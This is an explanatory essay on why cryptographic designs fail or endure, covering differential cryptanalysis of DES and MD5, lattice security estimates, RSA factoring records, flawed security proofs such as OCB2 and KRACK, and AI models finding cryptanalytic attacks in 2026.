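The attacks of 2004 and 2005 are a form of differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a small difference between two inputs spreads through a calculation. Wang's team worked out, bit by bit, a path along which the differences would cancel by the end. The path works only if many bits inside the calculation have particular values. The team adjusted the messages so that many of these conditions held automatically, instead of trying random messages until one met them all. The technique was general enough that their 2004 paper also gave collisions in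 three other hash functions.

The new idea was enough to break MD5, since the first collisions took only about an hour on a large IBM computer. The 2005 attack on SHA-1 required too much computation for researchers to carry out, and they found the first collision only after refinements to the attack and faster hardware.

Both hash functions stayed in use long after the first warnings. In 1996, someone defending MD5 could have replied that Dobbertin's collision began from a value that MD5 never uses. This was true, and MD5 stood for another eight years, but a better technique could overcome that obstacle. Protocols also stay in use after warnings. In 2011, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo took two minutes to recover login cookies, including one for a PayPal account, from connections protected by TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. According to Cryptographic competitions' *Disasters*, others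 had pointed out the flaw by 2004 and a newer version of TLS had fixed it, but almost all secure websites still used the old version.

### Lattice estimates and slow erosion

Many post-quantum designs depend on a problem called learning with errors. The attacker gets a long list of linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong, and has to solve for the secret numbers. The number of unknowns is called the dimension. In the best attacks, the attacker turns the equations into a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and looks for unusually short distances between the points.

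A 2010 paper proposed using dimension 256 and estimated that an attack would take about 2^150 operations. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, describes how later papers each removed some bits of security. No single paper did great damage, but attacking dimension 256 now takes far fewer than 2^150 operations. FrodoKEM, a cautious design descended from the 2010 proposal, uses a dimension of at least 640. Two papers, in October and December 2025, each claimed to save attackers a few more bits. Another, in February 2026, claimed a similar saving against ML-KEM, the standard that NIST based on Kyber, by using the extra structure of its lattices.

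Kyber has little room for such losses. Its designers' best estimate for attacking the smallest version was 2^151 operations, only 8 bits above NIST's minimum. Bernstein notes that a later paper easily removed almost 10 bits from attacks of this kind, which would bring the estimate slightly below the minimum. But these figures leave out the work of reading and writing a huge memory, and NIST thought that Kyber would probably meet its target if that work was included. Even if Kyber fell a few bits short, an attack would still be far from practical.

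Here progress came mostly from the many hours specialists spent improving well-known attacks, one modest idea at a time. The 2010 figure was an estimate of how well such attacks would do, and they did better than that. Security declined slowly enough for designers to respond by making the keys bigger.

It may not stay slow. In 2009 Craig Gentry proposed a system for computing on encrypted data, based on lattices with a lot of algebraic structure. A large quantum computer could now break the standard version. Kyber's designers knew about earlier attacks of this type and chose lattices with less structure. Bernstein, the blog's author, is not neutral, since he is campaigning against using ML-KEM without an older encryption method as a backup. But he raises a fair question about whether the difference between the broken lattices and Kyber's will keep Kyber secure. SIKE's supporters relied on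 a similar distinction, between equal and unequal walks, until it suddenly failed to protect SIKE.

### What reviewers catch

Reviewers were very good at analysing attacks they already knew about. For SIKE, the main one was a generic search for the secret walk, and they argued in detail over how much computing power and memory it would need. Outside researchers showed that it would need more memory than exists on the planet, so the SIKE team made the keys smaller. In its status report, NIST objected that the team had assumed too little memory for the attacker, and that two of the stronger versions each deserved a slightly lower security rating. NIST added that the error was unlikely to lead to a practical break. Within the month, a different attack broke SIKE.

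They did much worse with attacks that nobody had thought of yet, although several of them had identified the extra points as a possible weakness. NIST also held SIKE back for further study because it was still relatively new. That decision didn't require knowing how an attack would work, and it kept a broken design from becoming a standard.

Such worries are hard to turn into a prediction. Before July 2022, the attacks on variants of SIDH looked like the partial attacks that Aumasson finds reassuring. But they showed only how far known methods were from breaking SIKE itself, and Castryck and Decru used a different method. These four cases are also all designs that were broken. Unbroken designs have features that worry people too, and nobody seems to have counted how often such worries come true.

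Reviewers might well have found the attack on Rainbow by spending more hours on the same review, since specialists already knew the necessary tools. Finding the attack on SIKE required someone who knew both the protocol and Kani's area of mathematics, and even such a person might have missed it. Kristin Lauter, a mathematician who helped develop isogeny-based cryptography, had also worked on abelian surfaces. "So shame on me," she told Quanta Magazine, for not thinking of using them to break it.

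## Why have some ciphers held for decades?

The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew of the most important attack on their cipher about sixteen years before anyone published it, an advantage that the designers of SIKE and Rainbow lacked.

IBM developed DES around 1974, after a bank asked for a way to protect messages from its cash machines, and the US government made it the national standard in 1977. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, so people suspected a hidden trapdoor. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the team had stayed silent, after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), because its reasons would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a method that works against many ciphers.

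### How IBM hardened DES

DES encrypts each 64-bit block of the message in 16 rounds. Each round combines message bits with key bits and feeds the result through eight S-boxes, small lookup tables that each turn six bits into four.

An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a message through these rounds, but can follow the difference between two messages. A key bit of 1 flips the message bit it meets, and a key bit of 0 leaves it alone. Both messages get the same flips, so they still differ in exactly the same places afterwards. The attack works like this:

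1. Choose two messages that differ in a particular way, and get both encrypted.
2. Predict how the difference will change in each round. The S-boxes make this uncertain, but some outcomes are likelier than others. In one DES S-box, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give 2.
3. Repeat with new pairs until two ciphertexts differ in the predicted way. That pair probably followed the predicted path, which gives away part of the key.

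The chance of a path is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box along it, so IBM's team made sure every path was improbable. They allowed no output difference to occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs. They also required every one-bit change in an S-box's input to change at least two output bits, so differences spread to more S-boxes in the next round.

The best path left for an attacker goes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. Its chance of holding for two rounds is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the method in the late 1980s, needed a path to hold for about twelve rounds, which has a chance of about 1 in 234^6, or 1 in 2^47. Their attack therefore needs a machine holding the secret key to encrypt about 2^47 (160 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker.

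Coppersmith admits to "strong opinions" about DES, but others can check most of his account. The S-boxes are public, and by 1976 outside researchers had worked out several of the design rules from them alone. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir could break eight rounds of DES in minutes on a PC, but their attack on fifteen rounds did no more than beat a search through every key. By contrast, a differential attack broke the four-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, using 20 chosen messages.

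In 1992 Biham and Shamir extended their attack to all 16 rounds of DES. The attack requires the target to encrypt 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker. Since that is less than the 2^56 possible keys, this was an academic break. Coppersmith objects that the comparison is misleading, because attackers can try keys on their own machines but can't easily make a target encrypt trillions of messages.

### The short key

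DES finally became unusable because attackers could try every key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had warned in the 1970s that a 56-bit key was too short. May's *Cyphernomicon* describes a machine that Michael Wiener later designed on paper, which could find a DES key in days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

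The machine built to break DES tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every 56-bit key in nine days. It would need about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key. Reviewers had been right from the start that the DES key was too short, and exploiting that weakness took no new mathematics.

### AES and its unbroken rounds

IBM had secretly designed its S-boxes to resist differential cryptanalysis. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, did this openly by building their S-box from a published formula. As Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, the formula makes this resistance provably strong and helps show that the designers hid nothing in the S-box.

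Each round of AES replaces all 16 bytes of the block using the S-box, moves them around, mixes them in groups of four, and adds key bits. The best attacks on seven of the ten rounds exploit a regularity in the middle four. When 256 messages that differ only in one byte go through four rounds, and one byte of each result is recorded, only about 2^200 of the 2^2048 sequences of 256 bytes can occur. The attacker lists those sequences in advance, guesses enough of the key to undo the other three rounds, and checks whether the result is on the list.

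Later teams greatly shortened the list and reduced the guessing. Undoing three rounds originally required guessing nine bytes of key. Undoing a fourth the same way would require guessing all 16 bytes of a round key, which is no better than trying every key.

In 2000, the year before AES became a standard, an attack on seven rounds with a 128-bit key was barely faster than trying every key. By 2008 the attack complexity had fallen to about 2^117. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2012) lowered it to 2^99, and in 2026 an AI model lowered it to about 2^90. For five rounds, *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES* (Bar-On, Dunkelman and colleagues) lowered the complexity from 2^32 to under 2^22, and another team that included Dunkelman later reached 2^16. But none of this work produced a comparable attack on eight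 rounds.

A 2011 attack covers all ten rounds of AES-128, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key, so cryptographers generally consider it a more efficient search rather than a break. Other attacks work against the full versions of AES with 192-bit and 256-bit keys, but only if the attacker can get messages encrypted under several keys that are related in a known way. Well-designed systems don't give attackers that opportunity.

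Security margins vary a lot between unbroken ciphers. According to Fluri and colleagues, attackers have reached about seven of the 20 rounds of ChaCha, a widely used stream cipher, but 29 of the 31 rounds of PRESENT, a cipher for small devices. PRESENT dates from 2007, so a cipher can survive for a long time with a thin margin.

### RSA and the 40 quadrillion years

RSA, the first practical public-key scheme, is named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. The public key includes the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor it (recover the two primes) can read the messages. In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit product and offered $100 for decrypting it. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit product would take at least 40 quadrillion years on a hypothetical computer much faster than any that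 existed.

*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* reports how Atkins, Graff and colleagues solved it in April 1994. About 600 volunteers ran the calculation on more than 1,600 computers for about seven months, and the message turned out to be the paper's title. Most of the error in Rivest's estimate was unrelated to hardware. On the imaginary machine he assumed, a factoring method invented in the 1980s would probably have needed about two months, which is 240 quadrillion times faster than he expected. His estimate was therefore about 58 bits too high. Rivest couldn't remember how he had arrived at the estimate, and Atkins and colleagues suspect that he also miscounted a zero.

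RSA survived this because its users could switch to larger numbers, and they had to keep doing so. Atkins and colleagues warned that anyone with a few million dollars and a few months could break 512-bit keys, which were then common.

| Challenge number | Size in bits | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | April 1994 |
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 |
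| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 |

Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 years of computing time on powerful processor cores, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, factored the most recent number with help from the AI model Claude. That effort depended on coordinating a lot of computing capacity rather than on a new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). The recommended minimum for RSA is now 2,048 bits.

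### Cheap for the defender, expensive for the attacker

DES, AES and RSA all benefit from the imbalance that Schneier pointed out, in which a little extra work for the user creates far more work for the attacker.

| Change | Extra work for the user | Extra work for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| From DES to triple DES with two keys | 3 times | Up to 2^56 times |
| From six rounds of AES to seven | 1.2 times | About 2^50 times |
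| From AES-128 to AES-256 | 1.4 times | 2^128 times |
| From 862-bit RSA to 2,048-bit | About 13 times | About 2^34 times |

Triple DES runs DES three times in a row. The figure for attackers is lower if they have many messages with their ciphertexts. The third row compares the work of trying every key. For RSA, the figure for the user's computation assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which the time to use a private key grows roughly with the cube of its length. The figure for the attacker's computation comes from Cook's *New RSA number factored*.

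Because factoring methods are so much better than blind search, RSA needs about 35 more bits of key to double the attacker's work, while AES needs only one.

A large security margin protects designers from their own mistakes. If somebody found an attack a trillion times faster than trying every key, breaking DES would take only about 2^16 operations, which is trivial, but breaking AES-128 would still take 2^88. An error as large as Rivest's would leave AES-128 with 70 bits of security, which a rich attacker could overcome, but AES-256 would still have 198 bits, which nobody could overcome.

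All these figures assume that attacks keep scaling the way known attacks do. In SIKE's case they didn't, and longer keys added almost no protection. Longer keys would also do little to protect RSA against a large quantum computer, because the time it needs for factoring grows only modestly as the numbers get longer. The imbalance therefore depends on the best attacks found so far. It also isn't obvious that a rule for an AI system has any equivalent of a longer key.

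### Mathematics and muddle

Designers of symmetric ciphers such as AES are free to combine many operations that are fast to compute and very hard to describe with simple equations, because the receiver only has to run the steps backwards with the same key. Designers of public-key schemes have much less freedom. They need a calculation that anyone can do but only the holder of a secret can reverse, and people have found only a handful of mathematical problems that allow this. The structure that lets the owner reverse the calculation may also help an attacker.

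*Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) quotes Ian Cassels, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle" and warned that without the muddle, an attacker can turn the mathematics against you. Cook counts AES as muddle. He thinks new mathematics is more likely to threaten RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of public-key schemes with much shorter keys than RSA's, than AES. He also sees no reason why lattice schemes should be immune.

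The distinction fits the collapse of SIKE, where a theorem about the underlying structure removed nearly all the security at once, but it doesn't predict failure rates well. In the NIST competitions, about 24 per cent of the hash functions and symmetric ciphers had known practical breaks, compared with 29 per cent of the post-quantum public-key schemes. MD5 and SHA-1 were full of muddle and were broken anyway. AES also has some structure, and the 2026 attack on seven rounds exploits the formula behind its S-box.

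On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed unpublished discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA's accompanying guidance still allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the guidance's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the same larger keys. If Valsorda is right, elliptic curves have at least an academic break, and longer keys may again keep them usable for a while.

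### Design, scrutiny or luck?

RSA looks like the luckiest of the three. Its inventors badly overestimated the difficulty of factoring, and nothing they knew in 1977 ruled out a much faster method that would have made every key size insecure. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published another public-key scheme in 1978, and Shamir broke it in 1982.

Centuries of occasional interest in factoring had left much undiscovered when RSA appeared. People have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), so RSA might have been expected to do better. But few of them had much reason to factor very large numbers before RSA existed. After a few years of concentrated work, a major new method appeared in 1981, only four years after the challenge.

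DES owed more to its designers, but they also had some luck. Around 1993 Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. IBM's team had required that no single output bit of an S-box be too close to a simple sum of input bits, which helped DES resist Matsui's attack. A stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have helped more, but as far as Coppersmith could recall, the team hadn't used one.

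AES has lasted 25 years as a standard, but that alone doesn't rule out luck. The post-quantum designs that survived their first round of evaluation were later broken at an average hazard of about 0.06 a year. A cipher facing that hazard every year would have a 22 per cent chance of lasting 25 years, so a few survivors would be no surprise. The history of attacks on weakened versions of AES, which have fewer rounds, is better evidence against luck. Since 2000, cryptanalysts have reduced the work needed to attack seven rounds by a factor of more than a hundred billion, but they still have no comparable attack on eight rounds.

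## Does a proof of security protect a design?

Nobody has proved that AES is secure. People trust it because capable attackers keep failing to break it, but that is evidence only about the attackers who have tried so far. A proof could give more assurance, because a theorem holds however clever or patient the attacker is. Most of the encryption schemes that people build on top of AES come with a proof of security, as do many protocols and public-key schemes. Some designs with such proofs have been broken anyway, including one that had been in an international standard for nine years.

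### How a reduction works

Nearly all these proofs are reductions, which turn an attack on the design into a solution to a supposedly hard problem. Counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages with AES, has one of the simplest.

AES encrypts only 16 bytes at a time. In counter mode, the sender runs the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on through AES with the secret key. The outputs form a keystream, a string of random-looking bits. The sender flips every message bit that lines up with a 1 in the keystream. The receiver generates the same keystream and flips those bits back.

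The hard problem is telling AES from pure chance. Imagine a sealed box that accepts a number and returns 16 bytes. It either runs AES with a secret key or makes up random bytes for each new number, and the assumption is that nobody without the key can tell which. Now suppose somebody has a program that wins the two-message game against counter mode. They could use it to find out what is in the box:

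1. Play the challenger. Let the program submit two messages of equal length, and flip a coin to choose one.
2. Encrypt the chosen message with a keystream from the box.
3. Give the program the ciphertext and let it guess which message it was.
4. If the guess is right, answer "AES". If not, answer "random".

If the box is random, the keystream is too, and the ciphertext contains no information about which message was encrypted, so the program guesses correctly exactly half the time. If the box runs AES, the program does better, say 60 per cent. A test that answers "AES" whenever the program guesses correctly would then give that answer 60 per cent of the time for AES and 50 per cent for the random box, and a few hundred repetitions would be enough to tell them apart. So nobody can have such a program if AES is indistinguishable from a random box.

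The theorem has limits, and each of them leaves room for an attack.

| Part of the theorem | In this example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker only reads ciphertexts | Someone who alters them. Flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit of the message |
| Condition of use | No number goes through AES twice with the same key | A device that restarts its count |
| Assumption | AES outputs look random | A new attack on AES |
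| Amount | After 18 terabytes, the attacker's advantage is at most about 2^-48, plus whatever they gain from weaknesses in AES | Much larger volumes. After about 300 million terabytes, the theorem guarantees nothing |

The last row is there because AES never returns the same block for two different numbers, while a random box occasionally would. With n blocks, this difference can add about n²/2^128 to the attacker's advantage.

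The proof also has to be correct, which isn't always the case.

### The dishonest participant

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computer users confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key and invents a nonce, a random number for a single use. Leaving out the steps for looking up keys, the protocol has three messages:

| Message | From and to | Contents |
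|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Bob | Alice's nonce and her name, encrypted for Bob |
| 2 | Bob to Alice | Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce, encrypted for Alice |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob |

Only Bob can read message 1, so when Alice's nonce comes back in message 2, she concludes that she has reached Bob. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice from message 3.

In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a formal logic for checking this kind of reasoning. Their analysis of the protocol was favourable, and treated the nonces as secrets that only Alice and Bob share. But the logic assumed that everyone taking part was honest. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder who is also an ordinary user of the network, with a key of his own. Call him Ivan. The attack begins when Alice contacts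 him for some legitimate reason:

1. Alice sends Ivan her nonce and her name, encrypted for him.
2. Ivan decrypts this, encrypts the same contents for Bob, and sends them on. Bob thinks that Alice is contacting him.
3. Bob replies with Alice's nonce and his own, encrypted for Alice. Ivan intercepts the reply. He can't read it, so he forwards it to Alice.
4. Alice finds her own nonce and a new one, just as she expects from Ivan. She sends the new one back, encrypted for Ivan.
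5. Ivan decrypts Bob's nonce, encrypts it for Bob, and sends it to him.

Bob is now sure that he is talking to Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can ask it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own, and quote both nonces to make the request look genuine.

Adding Bob's name to message 2 repairs the protocol, because Alice then sees "Bob" in a message that should have come from Ivan, and stops. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, had a program search a small version of the network for attacks. The program found the attack above in the original protocol and none in the repaired one, and Lowe proved that the result carries over to networks of any size. That proof still assumed perfect encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later gave a proof that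 allows for how real encryption behaves.

The original protocol went unbroken for seventeen years, even though its core fits in three lines. An attacker only had to realize that a participant might cheat, which took no computing power or new mathematics.

### Two proofs with a gap between them

The WPA2 protocol secures most Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key. An encryption protocol, usually based on AES in counter mode, then protects the traffic.

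WPA2's handshake and its encryption both had security proofs. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) covered the handshake, with a separate proof for each part of the standard. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure as long as the packet count never repeats under the same key. By 2017, WPA2 had also gone more than a decade without any attack except password guessing, according to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017).

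Mathy Vanhoef found a better one while rereading some Wi-Fi code that he had already read many times. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. He and Frank Piessens turned this into an attack called KRACK:

1. The router sends the third handshake message. The phone installs the key and starts counting packets from zero.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's confirmation.
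3. The router assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key again and resets the count to zero, so its next packets reuse the old keystream.

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out its keystream, and then read any other packet encrypted with it.

KRACK doesn't contradict either proof. The handshake still keeps the key secret and confirms who is at each end, and the encryption is still secure if the count never repeats. But nobody had proved that the handshake installs each key only once. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concludes that people had looked closely at the two parts but apparently never at how they were connected. *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11* (Brzuska and Jacobsen, 2017), published seven months before KRACK became public, didn't reveal the problem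 either.

Similar gaps occur between a design and its written specification. DAGS, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, needs three independent random functions. According to Fluri and colleagues, the specification lets programmers use the same hash function for all three without keeping them separate. A program that follows the specification exactly leaks the information the design was meant to hide. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, AI models broke 14 designs at full strength. The researchers attribute two of these breaks to the design, two to gaps in the specification and ten to mistakes in the code.

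Proving the code correct removes many such mistakes, but others remain. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several machines) whose developers had proved the code correct with a proof checker. They found 16 bugs caused by false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly about the interfaces between verified and unverified code. They then built a testing tool that focused on those interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

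### Errors in the proof itself

OCB2 is a method for encrypting a message with AES and adding a tag, a short code that reveals tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of security, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who has seen one suitable message can forge another. They were rereading the proof for educational purposes, not looking for an attack, when they found what looked like a tiny flaw. They believed the design was secure, so they first tried to repair the proof.

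OCB2 disguises the inputs to AES with a secret mask, L, which depends on the key and the message's nonce. E stands for AES with the secret key, and ⊕ for the bit-flipping operation from counter mode. Multiples of L follow special rules, under which 2L ⊕ 6L = 4L. The simplest form of the attack needs a two-block message. The first block must equal c, a constant that OCB2 uses to record the length of a full block, and the attacker must know the second block, M.

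1. The attacker sees two ciphertext blocks, E(c ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L and E(c ⊕ 4L) ⊕ M. Knowing M, they work out E(c ⊕ 4L) from the second.
2. They combine the first block with c and send the receiver the result, as a one-block message with the same nonce.
3. The receiver decrypts it by removing E(c ⊕ 2L), which leaves c ⊕ 2L.
4. The correct tag for a one-block message m is E(m ⊕ 6L). Here that is E(c ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L), which equals E(c ⊕ 4L). The attacker worked out this value in step 1, so they can attach the right tag.

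In the attack on OCB2, the receiver accepts a message that nobody wrote. OCB2 applies the mask both before and after AES for most blocks, but only before AES for the last one. An earlier theorem allows a design to use both methods only if they never share a mask, and the proof of OCB2's security did not account for this condition. In the attack, the sender uses the mask 2L in one way and the receiver uses it in the other.

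About two weeks after the forgeries, Bertram Poettering announced that OCB2 also fails to keep messages secret, and three days later Tetsu Iwata showed how to recover whole messages. In January 2019 the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), told people to stop using OCB2, and the second edition of the standard, from ISO/IEC (2020), leaves it out. A provably secure repair adds one ⊕ per message.

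Its successor OCB3, one of the winners of the CAESAR competition, isn't vulnerable to this attack. But according to *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024), its security proof also depends on an unstated condition, which can fail if the nonces are short. Users then lose both secrecy and protection against forgery until they change the key.

KINDI, the encryption scheme that an AI model broke in 2026, relied on a false lemma. An attacker can sometimes learn a private key by sending slightly altered ciphertexts and watching how the receiver reacts. The standard defence is for the receiver to encrypt the decrypted message again and reject any ciphertext that doesn't match. This takes extra time, and KINDI's designers left it out, citing a lemma that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given key. Fluri and colleagues report that small changes to a ciphertext can leave the key unchanged,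 which is enough for the attack to work.

The error in OCB2's proof survived for fourteen years, and the one in KINDI's for more than eight. OCB2 was prominent and had many readers, so neglect can't explain why its error lasted so long. A proof-checking program would probably have exposed both errors, because it rejects any step that hasn't been justified.

### When the assumption fails

Even a correct proof with the right threat model gives no protection if the problem it assumes to be hard turns out to be easy. SIKE's proof assumed that it was hard to work out the shared key from the public curves and the extra points. Castryck and Decru solved that problem, so the proof no longer protected anyone, although its reduction was still valid.

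An assumption can also weaken gradually. The cr.yp.to blog gives the example of ring-LWE, a version of learning with errors that uses lattices with extra structure. In 2012 three researchers offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for it. They proved that anyone who could solve random examples of ring-LWE could also solve the hardest cases of a problem on ideal lattices, the highly structured kind that Gentry had used in 2009. The designers of NewHope, Kyber's direct predecessor, repeated this argument. Attacks on ideal lattices have since improved so much that, in Bernstein's view, no expert would now recommend relying on these lattices. The theorem therefore no longer gives much reason to think ring-LWE is hard, though it may well be.

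### How much security the theorem promises

In the counter-mode proof, an attack on the scheme gives an almost equally good attack on AES. Cryptographers call such a reduction tight. In a loose reduction, the resulting attack is much less effective than the original, so the design may be far easier to break than the problem its proof relies on.

A loss of this kind appears when an attacker has many targets. Suppose an attacker can decrypt one of 2^40 ciphertexts but can't choose which. You could use this attacker against one particular ciphertext by hiding it among 2^40 − 1 others, but the attacker would decrypt the one you want only once in 2^40 tries on average. So even if a single ciphertext has 128 bits of security, this argument guarantees only 88 bits for the whole collection.

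For FrodoKEM, the cautious lattice design, this loss was real. Its smallest version computes each ciphertext from a random 128-bit value and the public key. An attacker can guess values, compute the ciphertexts they would produce, and compare each one with all 2^40 targets at once, and should find a match after about 2^88 guesses. Bernstein considers this feasible today for an attacker with very large resources. The attack also disproves the designers' claim that their parameters "comfortably match their target security levels with a large margin". The FrodoKEM team renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and replaced it with a revised design. Bernstein still lists FrodoKEM as unbroken in his tally, because the attack doesn't make FrodoKEM easier to break than AES-128.

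Kyber's documentation also describes one of its reductions as "non-tight" without giving the size of the gap, though nobody has shown how to exploit it. Some people support ML-KEM by citing a different theorem, which connects random lattice problems to the hardest ones, but that theorem applies only to much larger lattices. According to the blog, the most careful published proof needs a dimension well above 10,000, while the largest version of ML-KEM has dimension 1,024.

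### What proofs have prevented

The repair of WPA2 is some of the best evidence in favour of proofs, because people tried it both with and without one. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures against key reinstallation attacks and argued informally that they would work. The IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the attack that bypassed both. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than they had expected and called for a formal model.

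*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents a formal model of WPA2 that includes the handshake, the encryption and the sleep mode that phones use to save power. The model also lets the attacker exploit a repeated packet number. When the model had no countermeasures, the proof program found the KRACK attacks. With certain countermeasures added, it proved that no attack within the model can succeed. This proof rules out many attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which the earlier informal arguments could not do.

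A proof is even more useful before release. Researchers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, with several formal methods before it was published in 2018. In 2016 a team that included Cremers found that a proposed feature for logging in partway through a connection would have let an attacker impersonate users. The designers changed the feature while the protocol was still a draft. WPA2 had no comparable analysis until its flaw was in billions of devices. Cremers and colleagues suspect this was because WPA2 is complex, with counters and nonces that interact across many mechanisms, while the design of TLS 1.3 is relatively easy to analyse.

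These examples don't show that designs with proofs fail less often. Bernstein complains that neither side of the debate has the figures to settle this. He quotes one defence of provable security which claims that design errors "usually" allow attacks that avoid solving the hard problem, and that a reduction would rule out such attacks. It cites Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on an older standard for encrypting with RSA, but supports "usually" only with anecdotes. A survey by critics lists many failures of "provably secure" designs, but doesn't count the failures of other designs or the total number of designs of each kind.

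Counting would be difficult because someone would first have to decide what qualifies as a proof. Accepting only reductions from RSA would exclude all post-quantum designs, while accepting any reduction would allow a proof that a design is as secure as itself. The failures described here don't help with the count, since they are well known because the proofs were supposed to prevent them.

### Checking the statement

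Of these attackers, only those who broke SIKE solved a problem that a proof had assumed to be hard. Ivan never breaks the encryption, and neither KRACK nor the attack on OCB2 needs any weakness in AES. The sound proofs held for what they covered, and the attackers exploited something else. Greater capability helps an attacker find what a correct theorem omits, but it doesn't help against the theorem itself unless the attacker can also defeat its assumption.

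Anyone relying on a proof therefore has to examine its statement as carefully as they would otherwise have examined the design. This includes checking whether the attacker in the theorem can do everything a real one can, whether the system meets the conditions of use, and whether the promised amount of security is enough. Examining the statement is usually less work. The two-message game takes four steps to describe, while the Wi-Fi standard runs to more than 3,000 pages. But reviewers also have to notice what the statement omits, and they don't do this reliably. The theorem about WPA2's handshake was public for twelve years before anyone pointed out that it didn't require the phone to install each key only once.

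## What has changed now that AI systems do cryptanalysis?

In 2026, AI models began finding flaws in designs that experts had already reviewed. These findings are an unusually direct test of expert review, because a new kind of attacker examined the same designs.

| Month in 2026 | Result | What it breaks | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Attack on HAWK | The security claims of a signature scheme in a NIST competition | Every signature scheme in use |
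| July | Faster attack on seven rounds of AES | Nothing in use | The full ten rounds |
| July | Attack on SpoC | A lightweight cipher that NIST had passed over | Other lightweight ciphers |
| October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | A common assumption about how hard some problems are | Ciphers at their current key sizes, as far as anyone has shown |
| November | Quantum attack on structured lattices | The belief that such lattices become exponentially harder to attack as they grow | NIST's lattice standards at their current sizes |
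| December | US notice of undisclosed findings | Some systems in use, which the notice doesn't name | NIST's post-quantum standards, according to the companies involved |

### HAWK and the missing symmetry

HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme from 2022, reached the third round of NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures after two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost Anthropic estimates at $100,000. The employee supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about managing the project.

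The same lattice, or grid of points, can be described in many ways. *Summary of the HAWK attack* compares a tidy description, which gives short directions for getting around the grid, with a scrambled one, which gives long directions to the same points. HAWK's private key is a tidy description and its public key is a scrambled one. Scrambling a description is easy, but cryptographers believe unscrambling it is very hard.

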